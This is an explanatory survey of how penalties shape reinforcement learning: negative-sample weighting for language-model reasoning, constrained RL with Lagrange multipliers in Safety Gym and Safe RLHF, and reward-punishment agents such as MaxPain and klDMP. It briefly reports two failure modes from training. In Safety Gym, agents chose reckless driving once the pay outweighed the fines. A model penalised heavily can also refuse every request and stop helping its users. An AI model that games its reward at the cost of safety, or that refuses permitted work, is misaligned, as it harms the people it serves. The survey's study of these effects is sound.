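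*ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the imbalance in terms of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It measures each answer by the average of −ln π over its tokens, which is 0.69 if every token has probability 0.5 and 4.61 if every token has probability 0.01. If one right answer has a weight of +0.5 and one old wrong answer has a weight of −0.5, the weights balance. But if the right answer's tokens have probability 0.5 and the wrong answer's have fallen to 0.01, the sizes of their contributions to the loss are 0.35 and 2.3. The loss exaggerates the difference in how hard each answer pushes, since the push on a single logit can at most double as a token's probability falls from 0.5, but it does identify answers that the model has already moved away from.

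GRPO and PPO normally limit this damage by comparing a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a penalty stops applying to a token once its probability has fallen by a fifth. This requires storing the original probabilities and matching them to the right tokens and model version. Liu and colleagues want to avoid this bookkeeping. Their simplest fix multiplies every negative weight by a fixed number below 1, and they report that it makes training much more stable. Their main method divides each answer's weight by its current average of −ln π. In the example, the weights become +0.72 for the right answer and −0.11 for the old wrong one.

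The age of the samples also affects which tokens matter most. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) examines two earlier studies that gave opposite advice. One, which made 16 updates per batch, found it better to focus on uncertain tokens, which are often unlikely. The other, which made only 2 updates per batch, found that unlikely tokens disrupted training.

According to the paper's analysis, unlikely tokens contribute most to the update when the samples are fresh. As the model changes, the probabilities of these tokens vary much more in relative terms, so the limit on changes removes more of them from the update, and likely tokens then contribute most. The formula simplifies how probabilities change, but the same reversal appears in measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Advice about penalising rare mistakes may therefore work in one training system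 and fail in another that reuses its samples more.

Training on old samples can be stable if the penalty has a target. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual update with a regression that moves each answer's probability towards a calculated value. A setting in the formula controls how far the probabilities may move. If it is 1 and two of eight answers are right, each right answer should become about 1.9 times as likely as when the model wrote it, and each wrong answer about 0.7 times as likely. The penalty stops once a wrong answer's probability reaches that level, and if the probability falls further, the update raises it.

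With this method, training remained stable when the model writing the answers was more than 400 updates behind the model learning from them. The method also scored higher on three mathematics contests than a version of GRPO that corrects for old samples. The danger therefore seems to come from combining old wrong answers with a penalty that has no lower limit.

### How much weight to put on failures

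Weighted-REINFORCE puts ten times as much weight on each wrong answer as on each right one. Decugis and colleagues tested milder imbalances over much longer runs, training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. They started from group-centred weights, where successes and failures have equal total weight, and divided the weights of failures by a number δ, so δ = 0.5 doubles them.

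Putting more weight on successes made the model's outputs less varied, as Zhu and colleagues had found. Putting more weight on failures kept entropy high and made early learning fast, but the reward eventually declined, Pass@100 dropped and ordinary group centring caught up. High entropy therefore did not guarantee that the model could find many right answers. Some of the variety may have been in wrong answers or unimportant wording.

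The researchers looked for the cause in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training can change these in many independent directions or mostly in one. In the runs that emphasised failures, a single direction in the output layer accounted for 78 to 96 per cent of the change, compared with just over 60 per cent in the balanced runs. Unlike the right solutions, which resembled each other, the failures were wrong in many unrelated ways, so most of the effects cancelled when training added up the penalties, leaving a general push against tokens that don't belong in code. This push helps at first, but it cannot teach the model to solve harder problems.

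Their own method, FADE, changes the balance between successes and failures during training. It starts with equal total weight on each and gives extra weight to hard problems. When entropy falls below a target, set at half its starting level, FADE puts more weight on failures, up to about 3.3 times as much. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best single-try accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weighting.

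Zhu and colleagues had suggested the opposite order, with wrong-only training as a possible warm-up before standard training. The two groups may disagree because their runs differed in length and their tasks differed in type. Both found that penalties give quick gains at first but do harm when relied on for too long.

### Plausible mistakes and obvious ones

The choice of wrong answers also matters. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first copy's and chose the option with the highest result. This differs from a penalty during training because the second copy learned to imitate mistakes, but it let the researchers vary the wrong examples separately from the right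 ones.

The open model Mistral-7B got 60 per cent of a set of school science questions right before fine-tuning and 66 per cent after training on right answers. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised the score to 81 per cent. Most of the gain came from a few hundred examples. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right examples typically added less than one point. The researchers conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed, since a few hundred wrong answers could not have supplied it.

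Plausible wrong options from the same question worked best. For a question about which substance is a compound, "salt water" was more useful than an answer to a different science question, which was more useful than a sentence about playing the piano. Even the unrelated sentences brought accuracy to about 70 per cent. The results apply only to choosing an answer from a list, and the copy trained on mistakes may have partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options.

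Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested plausible mistakes in models that write out their own solutions. They trained a separate model to produce convincing wrong solutions by rewarding it for good format, coherent reasoning and a wrong final answer. They then paired these solutions with right ones and trained other models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning, this training raised the average score on seven tests by 2.03 per cent. Across three models, the separate model was the only source of wrong answers in the comparison that always improved on reinforcement learning alone.

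A near miss can be both the most useful mistake to learn from and the most dangerous to penalise as a whole, because the error lies in a few tokens and the rest of the text may be correct. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that penalising nearly right answers does the most damage to right ones. Hamdan and Yuret compare two copies of the model, and DPO compares two answers, so much of the effect of the shared text cancels and the difference counts for more. The cancellation in DPO is imperfect, and DPO can also make preferred answers less likely. Wrong-only training makes no such comparison within a problem, so it penalises the correct steps in a near miss along with the error.

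## A robot with a limit on collisions

When rewards and penalties are added into one score, enough reward can outweigh a penalty. A designer may instead set a separate limit on something like a robot's collisions. Training usually enforces the limit by penalizing each collision, with the algorithm adjusting the size of the penalty as it learns.

### A shortcut worth 10 points

A warehouse robot gets 20 points for a delivery along the main aisle and 30 for one through a shortcut, which is faster. Once trained, it never hits anything in the aisle, but it has a 0.1 chance of a collision in the shortcut. If a collision loses F points, the shortcut is worth 30 − 0.1F on average, which is more than 20 for any F below 100. Even a penalty of 50, five times the shortcut's extra reward, lowers the shortcut's average by only 5 points, because the robot collides on just one trip in ten.

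The penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of incurring the penalty. If the shortcut led to a collision only one time in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000, and larger still if it applied only to detected collisions. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is the best policy, and OpenAI reports seeing agents behave this way in training.

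Making the penalty enormous can fail while the robot is still clumsy. Suppose that before training it collides on three deliveries in ten, whichever route it takes.

| Penalty for a collision | Trained robot: aisle | Trained robot: shortcut | Untrained robot: aisle | Untrained robot: shortcut | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 22 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| 120 | 20 | 18 | −16 | −6 | 0 |

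With a penalty above 100, the trained robot prefers the aisle, but the untrained robot does best by standing still. A robot that stands still gets no practice, so it may never learn to drive well enough to make driving worthwhile. No fixed penalty in this example both keeps the untrained robot driving and keeps the trained robot out of the shortcut. Language models are in much the same position when they stop answering questions because most of their early answers lose points.

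*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) measured both errors in a small grid world with a goal and a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. The researchers tried lava penalties from 0 to 5. Agents trained with small penalties ended up in the lava, while large penalties slowed learning.

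### Choosing the limit and letting training find the price

In a constrained problem, the designer specifies how much harm is acceptable. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, which might be 1 if the robot touches something it shouldn't and 0 otherwise. The task is to

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where E means the average over episodes and d is the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), argue that safety requirements naturally have this form, because once a system meets the requirement there is little value in pushing the harm lower still. They also point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts.

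Someone still has to define the cost, and a badly defined cost can produce an unsafe agent, just as a badly defined reward can. Ray and colleagues accept this, but expect a separate cost to be easier to reuse. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product may need a new reward, but it can keep the same cost for hitting a person.

The limit here applies to an average. With d = 25, a robot that has 50 collisions in half of its episodes and none in the rest is within the limit. Designers can instead limit the chance of a bad episode, the average over the worst few episodes, or the expected number of collisions in each state separately.

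The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two quantities using a Lagrange multiplier λ:

E[Σ r] − λ(E[Σ c] − d).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ points deducted for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under. The max keeps the price from going below zero, since a negative price would reward collisions.

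Suppose the limit is 25 collisions per episode and η is 0.05. With a constant penalty λ, the robot would settle at 65 − 20λ collisions, and each round of training moves it halfway to that number. The correct λ is therefore 2, but the algorithm isn't given this value and starts at 0.

| Round | Collisions per episode | Over or under the limit | New price λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | +40 | 2.0 |
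| 2 | 45 | +20 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 20 | −5 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 27.5 | +2.5 | 1.875 |

The penalty per collision reaches the right value after one round and then overshoots, because the robot's behaviour lags behind it. In round 3 the robot is exactly at the limit, but the penalty is still 3, so the robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The penalty then falls too far, and the robot breaks the limit again in round 8. These swings shrink until the penalty settles at 2. A smaller step size makes the swings smaller but brings collisions down more slowly. With η = 0.01, the robot would still have about 50 collisions in round 4.

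Starting with a low penalty for collisions and raising it later also helps the clumsy warehouse robot, which can learn to drive before the penalty becomes large. But the robot isn't guaranteed to learn quickly enough, and it keeps colliding with little penalty in the meantime.

### Safety Gym

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, was an early attempt to compare such methods on a common set of tasks. Its three simulated robots are a simple one that turns and moves on a flat surface, a three-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. Depending on the task, it also has to avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The three robots, three types of task and two levels of clutter make 18 test environments, and the layout changes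 at the start of every episode.

Any step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps and compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO trained on reward alone. TRPO keeps each change to the policy within a limited range, called a trust region. Two other algorithms added a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and TRPO. The fifth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), looks for the best update within the trust region that also respects the cost limit, and calculates a new penalty for each update.

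These are the averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each, relative to PPO:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Average cost throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed nearly all of the excess cost, but also between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return. CPO kept more of the return but broke the limit in almost every environment, which the researchers blame on errors in its approximations. This reversed a result in CPO's favour from an earlier paper Achiam co-wrote.

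A multiplier doesn't cure inaction, as the results for Doggo show. When trained using PPO without a limit, Doggo learned to walk and complete its tasks. With the multiplier, PPO resulted in contacts close to the limit, but its average return was 0.0 on the same scale, and TRPO's was 0.05. Doggo had to learn to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time, and the penalty on contacts apparently stopped it from learning to do anything useful. The simplest robot, which didn't have to learn to walk, did much better. In its environments, TRPO with a multiplier earned more than half the return of PPO without a limit.

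None of the five algorithms used a well-chosen fixed penalty, so the experiment compares adjustable penalties only with no penalty at all. The researchers also tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that better results may be possible.

The last column of the table matters if the robot trains in the real world, where collisions do damage. An algorithm that learns only from recent experience has to keep having accidents to learn how to avoid them. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many later benchmarks still compare only the return and cost of the finished policy, which leaves out the harm done during training.

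### When one large penalty is enough

If the penalty per collision eventually settles at a fixed value, the designer could in principle have used that value from the start. Several theoretical results give conditions under which this works, at least when the limit is zero collisions.

The argument is simplest in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022). Suppose every ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max. An agent makes a mistake after which failure is certain, but it can go on earning r_max for up to H steps before the failure happens. From then on it loses C at every step forever. If it had stayed safe, it would have earned at least r_min at every step. The mistake is never worthwhile if

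r_max(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) − Cγᴴ/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ),

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty C must exceed about 1.9 if failure can be ten steps away, and about 193 if it can be 50 steps away, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. The proof assumes that the system has no randomness, that failure can be avoided forever from the starting state, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can. Larger penalties leave the optimum unchanged, though in practice they can discourage exploration and make the numerical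 problem harder to solve. The researchers therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

The size of the penalty needed depends heavily on the other rewards. In one simulation, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If it earns 1 only at the desired position and speed, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 for being near the right position at any speed, it can collect reward on its way to a crash, and the penalty has to be about 111. If it instead loses points for moving fast and for using its thruster, staying safe becomes less rewarding, and the penalty has to be about 136.

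Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance. In their setting an unsafe state ends the episode, and a safe policy is one that makes this as unlikely as possible. They show that the best policy is always safe if the reward for an unsafe ending is below

the smaller of R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. C here is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. In the paper's smallest example, each step loses 1 point, the safe goal is two steps away and the unsafe state is one step away. Without randomness C is 1, so the penalty has to exceed the 2 points lost by walking to the goal. The penalty has to grow as the agent loses control over where it goes. The paper also claims that any smaller penalty makes the best policy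 unsafe, but this is wrong where the safe goal already gives more reward than the unsafe state. A robot one step from a safe bonus of 10 needs no penalty to choose it over an unsafe state worth nothing.

An agent can't usually calculate D and C, so the researchers estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far. They tested this on a harder version of a Safety Gym task, in which any collision ended the episode. Their method had far fewer failures than TRPO, TRPO with a multiplier or CPO, even when the cost limit for the last two was zero. Its returns were lower because it took longer routes around the obstacles.

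These results apply to failures that the agent should avoid entirely, or as far as possible. Massiani and colleagues expect a large penalty to be harmful where every policy carries some risk, and they leave open whether their guarantee still holds when a neural network approximates the values.

### A limit that calls for a mixture

A limit above zero can require a mixture of actions that no fixed penalty would make uniquely best. Suppose an agent has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other with a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. If the agent chooses the first action with probability q, its expected reward and expected cost are both q. The best permitted policy is therefore q = 0.5, which chooses each action half the time.

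With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the expected score is q(1 − λ). If λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the costly action, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the best policy never takes it, which gives up all the reward. At λ = 1 the score is zero for every q, so the even mixture ties with every other policy, including always taking the costly action.

Massiani and colleagues use a discounted version of this example. The permitted risk is 0.01, the discount factor is 0.1, and the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. At a penalty of exactly 10, every policy has the same score. The general theory guarantees that for some penalty the best permitted policy is among the highest-scoring ones, but not that training will find it rather than one of the others.

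Adjusting the penalty weight doesn't necessarily make the agent settle on the mixture either. Suppose the agent retrains fully after each change, the weight starts at 0.9 and η is 0.4. The agent always takes the costly action, so the weight rises by 0.4 × 0.5 to 1.1. The agent then never takes it, and the weight falls back to 0.9. The cost averages 0.5 over many rounds, but no single version of the agent has that average. The designer could save both versions and toss a coin to choose between them at the start of each episode.

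A fixed penalty can make the even mixture score highest if it applies to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. With a penalty of 2 per unit of excess, the score is q up to q = 0.5, and q − 2(q − 0.5) beyond it. It rises to 0.5 at the even mixture and falls to 0 at q = 1. But one action isn't enough to calculate this penalty, because it depends on how often the agent takes that action. If each action has a fixed score, the average score is a straight line in q, so it either peaks at one end or is flat.

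A constraint is equivalent to a penalty of the right size when the aim is to avoid a failure entirely and some policy can do so. When the limit permits some harm, a penalty of the right size may only make the best policy tie with others.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Training a language model involves a similar conflict between doing a task and avoiding harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one score covers both helpfulness and harm, a very helpful answer to a dangerous request can score well. A model that refuses every request avoids harm but doesn't help its users.

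Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had workers rank answers independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Workers also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, so that harmful answers tend to score above zero on the cost model and harmless ones below it. Workers agreed on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

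Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. This is hard to train for directly, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier as they trained the model. They began with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of collecting answers, labelling them and training. From the second round on, they also wrote new prompts to provoke harmful answers.

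On the researchers' own test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also preferred the final model, by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, which is also used in chess, these leads correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. In the third round the model was already well within the limit, so the penalty's weight stayed low and training could concentrate on helpfulness.

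The researchers also tried subtracting the cost with seven fixed multipliers between 0.01 and 100. Multipliers of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and those of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Multipliers of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged this comparison, still rated them below the adjustable multiplier. That is some evidence for adjusting the multiplier during training, though a fixed value between those tested might have done better. The fall to 2.45 per cent came from three rounds with new prompts and labels as well as from the adjustable multiplier.

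A limit on measured harm depends on how accurately harm is measured. In the second and third rounds, the cost models misclassified about 15 per cent of test answers when sorting them into safe and harmful. Training can bring the average score under the limit while some answers remain harmful, either because the cost model misjudges them or because very safe answers offset them.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

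RLHF normally includes one more penalty, for becoming too different from the model that training started with. The reward and cost models learned from a limited range of answers and may misjudge text unlike anything they have seen. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the full Safe RLHF problem as

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ τ,

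where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, τ is the limit and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y from the model in training. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. If the starting model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. With β = 0.1, the model loses 0.037 points.

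This penalty applies to change of any kind, good or bad. For a given price λ on cost, the best policy is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp((r − λc)/β).

A small β lets the scores dominate, while a large one keeps the model close to where it began, including its bad habits.

The KL penalty also breaks the tie in the two-action example. Suppose the starting model takes the harmful action with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. The formula multiplies these odds by exp((1 − λ)/β), so the even mixture is the single best policy when λ = 1 + β ln 9. With β = 0.1, λ is about 1.22. The score now has a single peak as q varies, and a fixed penalty λ can place that peak at the limit. But the designer would still have to know the starting odds to choose λ, which must be higher the more strongly the starting model favours the harmful action.

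### Constraints on language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since changed almost every part of Safe RLHF. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that take images as well as text, and updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average cost above the limit).

The penalty weight λ then always stays above zero, but it can recover slowly once it is small. With α = 0.1 and an excess of 1, one update raises a λ of 1 by about 10 per cent but a λ of 0.1 by only 1 per cent. The method also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ. At λ = 3, a quarter of the weight goes to reward and three-quarters to the collision penalty, so a high λ shifts the balance without making each training step larger.

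Other work tries to make the limit more dependable. A model can meet the limit on its training prompts and exceed it on new ones, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee against this. The paper's own method, HC-RLHF, aims to produce a model that meets the limit with high probability. RAD, a 2026 method from some of the same researchers, limits the whole distribution of costs, so that many mild answers can't simply offset a few very harmful ones.

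*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which avoids the delay and overshoot of an adjustable one but must be large enough from the start. SafeDPO (2025) drops reinforcement learning and trains directly on labelled answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing, by adjusting how it selects words, without changing its weights. Because the model never receives a training update for a harmful answer, any reduction in harm depends on keeping the adjustment in place.

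## Agents with a separate channel for punishment

Suppose an agent finds food worth +10 in a place where it also gets a shock worth −10. The total is zero, the same as for an empty place. Storing only the total is enough while those values stay fixed. But if the agent gets insulation that halves the shock, the place becomes worth +5. An agent that stored +10 and −10 separately can work this out immediately, while one that stored only the zero has to go back to find out.

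The agents described here predict punishment separately from reward and use the prediction to choose actions, unlike a robot with a separate cost limit. Okada (2004), in *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*, argued for a similar separation because a single score that mixes rewards and penalties can make it harder to balance trying new actions against using what the agent already knows. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* adds that no later reward can make up for some damage, such as an injury that kills an animal before it can use what it has learned.

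### Avoidance in animals and people

In the 1950s, the psychologist Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a shock. After the experimenters permanently switched off the shock, many dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials. A dog that jumps in time gets no shock whether or not the apparatus is on, so it never gets evidence that the shock has stopped, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food finds out immediately when the food stops.

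Another explanation is that avoiding the shock acts as a reward. If the dog expects −1 and gets 0, the outcome is 1 better than expected, just as a score of zero has a positive advantage when the baseline is negative. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* describes an account in which bursts of the brain chemical dopamine support learning from avoided pain. Animal studies have given mixed results, and there is little evidence from people. The surprise should also shrink as the dog comes to expect safety, so this is a better explanation of how the dog learns to jump than of why it keeps jumping. If the account is right, though, a single system that compares outcomes with expectations could learn both to approach food and to avoid shocks.

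*Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior* (Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams, 2015) reports a choice experiment in which people tended to repeat a choice that had just won them money, and the effect grew with the size of the win. They tended to avoid a choice that had just lost them money, but a large loss had no more effect than a small one. This difference is harder to fit on one scale, because a loss didn't act like a gain with a minus sign. It doesn't prove that the brain has two systems, since one system that recorded every loss as "bad", whatever its size, would behave the same way.

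### Learning the best case and the worst case

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, proposed an algorithm called MaxPain that learns what to do and what not to do in parallel. It keeps two estimates for each action, Q⁺ for reward and Q⁻ for punishment. In later versions, the program splits each reward r by its sign:

r⁺ = max(r, 0) and r⁻ = min(r, 0).

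This split works only if the good and bad events reach the agent separately. If the food and the shock arrive in the same step as a single reward of zero, both parts are zero and the information is lost.

When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the algorithm moves each estimate a little towards a target:

Q⁺(s, a) towards r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

Q⁻(s, a) towards r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

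The reward side learns as if the agent will take the best available action next, as in standard value learning, while the punishment side learns as if the agent will take the most painful one.

In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) use a small grid maze to show why the punishment side assumes the worst next action. Bumping into a wall gives a reward of −0.1, and everything else, including standing still, gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. If the punishment side assumed the best next action, every square would have a value of 0, because the agent can always avoid bumping. Under the worst-case assumption, an agent next to a wall bumps into it forever, which gives a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. The value is 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 one square further away and −0.81 two squares further away, so it indicates how far the agent is from danger.

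The zeros are, however, the true values for an agent that never bumps, and such an agent still represents the penalty of 0.1 for each individual bump. The value of −1 describes something the agent will never do if it behaves sensibly, so it is useful mainly as a warning while the agent is still learning or when it might bump by accident.

In one learning run in this maze, the agent using worst-case values did better than the best-case agent, which wandered almost at random. The worst-case agent reached the goal quickly at first, then found two safe squares and stayed there for a long time. This was reasonable because the goal gave no reward in this test.

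### Combining two policies

MaxPain combines the two estimates into one score for each action. Its successor, Deep MaxPain, estimates the values with neural networks and derives a separate policy from each set of values. The goal-seeking policy makes an action's probability proportional to exp(k⁺Q⁺), and the pain-avoiding policy makes it proportional to exp(k⁻Q⁻). The constants k⁺ and k⁻ are positive, and larger constants shift more probability to the actions with higher values. Because Q⁻ is negative, the pain-avoiding policy gives the highest probability to the action with the least pain. The agent follows a mixture of the two policies, with weight w on the goal-seeking policy and 1 − w on the pain-avoiding policy.

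Suppose a robot can follow a wall or take a slightly longer route across open floor.

| | Along the wall | Open floor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward value Q⁺ | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Punishment value Q⁻ | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Goal-seeking policy, k⁺ = 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Pain-avoiding policy, k⁻ = 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Mixture with w = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the mixture, the pain-avoiding policy cannot rule out an action by itself. Even if the wall route were so dangerous that this policy gave it zero probability, the robot would still take it 41 per cent of the time.

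Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of MountainCar, a task with an underpowered car in a valley. They reported much safer behaviour early in learning. Wang and Uchibe's 2024 experiments used a simulated Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner, in three mazes. The robot chose among five movements and received a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. Wang and Uchibe ran each method five times in each maze.

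The two-value agents chose which policy to follow by comparing the reward value with the size of the punishment value. The discount factors were 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for punishment. On an idealised grid, a square next to a wall therefore has a punishment value of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, equal in size to the reward for reaching the goal. One square further from the wall, the value is −4.5. The reward value exceeds 4.5 only within 11 moves of the goal, so a robot on that square would follow the pain-avoiding policy if the goal were more than 11 moves away. The discount factors therefore affect how cautious the robot is.

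The 2024 method, called softDMP, replaces the strict maximum and minimum with a formula that moves smoothly between them:

(1/η) × ln(average of exp(ηQ)).

For two actions with values 0 and −1, it gives −0.38 with η = 1 and −0.62 with η = −1. As η approaches zero, it approaches the plain average, −0.5. Large positive values of η bring it close to the maximum, 0, and large negative values bring it close to the minimum, −1.

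The punishment side has to learn about painful actions, but the robot avoids them and so collects little experience of them. Wang and Uchibe therefore keep two stores of past experience. If the pain-seeking policy would choose an action with probability 0.6 and the goal-seeking policy with probability 0.2, the experience goes to the punishment store with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The smoothed method generally produced shorter routes and fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain and DQN, a standard deep value-learning algorithm. Two stores usually worked better than one, though in the three-room maze two gave shorter routes and one gave fewer collisions. The rankings depended on the settings, and the comparison used the best η for each smoothed method. A single-value agent that averaged over its next actions also avoided collisions very well in two of the mazes, so an agent can get at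 least some of the benefit of caution without a second channel.

### Letting each policy influence the other

In June 2026, Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, connected the two sides during learning. In their new method, klDMP, the goal-seeking policy is

π⁺(a) proportional to π_avoid(a) × exp(ηQ⁺(a)).

The pain-avoiding policy has the same form, with the goal-seeking policy as its starting point. Each policy is therefore a reference for the other, like the starting model in a KL penalty on a language model, except that both policies keep changing. The targets for the two values also use these starting points, so information about pain can affect the reward estimates.

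For the two routes in the table, with η = 5, multiplying gives the wall route a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.47 for the mixture. The pain-avoiding policy can also now rule out an action completely, because if it gives an action a probability of zero, the goal-seeking policy does too.

A veto is risky early in training, when the estimates are poor. The researchers therefore blend each starting policy with a uniform one. With two actions and a blend of 30 per cent, no action's starting probability can fall below 0.15. In grid mazes with +1 for the goal and −0.1 for a collision, the version without blending learned too little about danger and took shortcuts. Blends of 30 to 60 per cent balanced speed and safety better. Separate stores of experience also helped, especially when each policy strongly influenced the other.

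They then returned to the three Turtlebot mazes and compared klDMP with DQN, softDMP and the single-value averaging agent, again with five runs each. DQN had the longest routes and the most collisions. The averaging agent was safer but took long routes. SoftDMP reduced collisions quickly at first, but its collision rate varied a lot in the three-room maze. At the start, klDMP learned slightly more slowly, but its collision rates were steadier and its routes were competitive in length.

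The connection between the policies probably explains little of this improvement. The best settings in the Turtlebot mazes were η = 1,000 and a 60 per cent uniform blend. With five movements, these settings keep the starting probability of each movement between 0.12 and 0.52. By the formula, the largest possible preference for one movement over another is equivalent to a difference in reward value of ln(0.52/0.12)/1,000, or about 0.0015. Reaching the goal is worth 5, and arriving one move later typically lowers the value by about 0.05. The punishment side could still influence the robot through the choice of which policy to follow, but softDMP includes that choice too.

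The researchers tuned klDMP's settings for these experiments, while the other methods used the best settings from the earlier work. Some of the gain may come from that tuning or from the network's extra policy outputs. So far the method handles only a fixed set of movements, and the designer has to choose the strength of the connection by hand. Like its predecessors, it learns from collisions and is not guaranteed to prevent them.

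### Danger as a flag

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) does not use numerical values. In one of its examples, action a always earns +1, while action b earns +5 for its first 800 uses and −10 for the next 800, and keeps alternating forever. An agent that keeps updating its estimates can come to rate b above a during each good run. If it counts only immediate rewards and moves its estimate a quarter of the way to each new result, it needs only five good results after a long bad run to rate b above a again.

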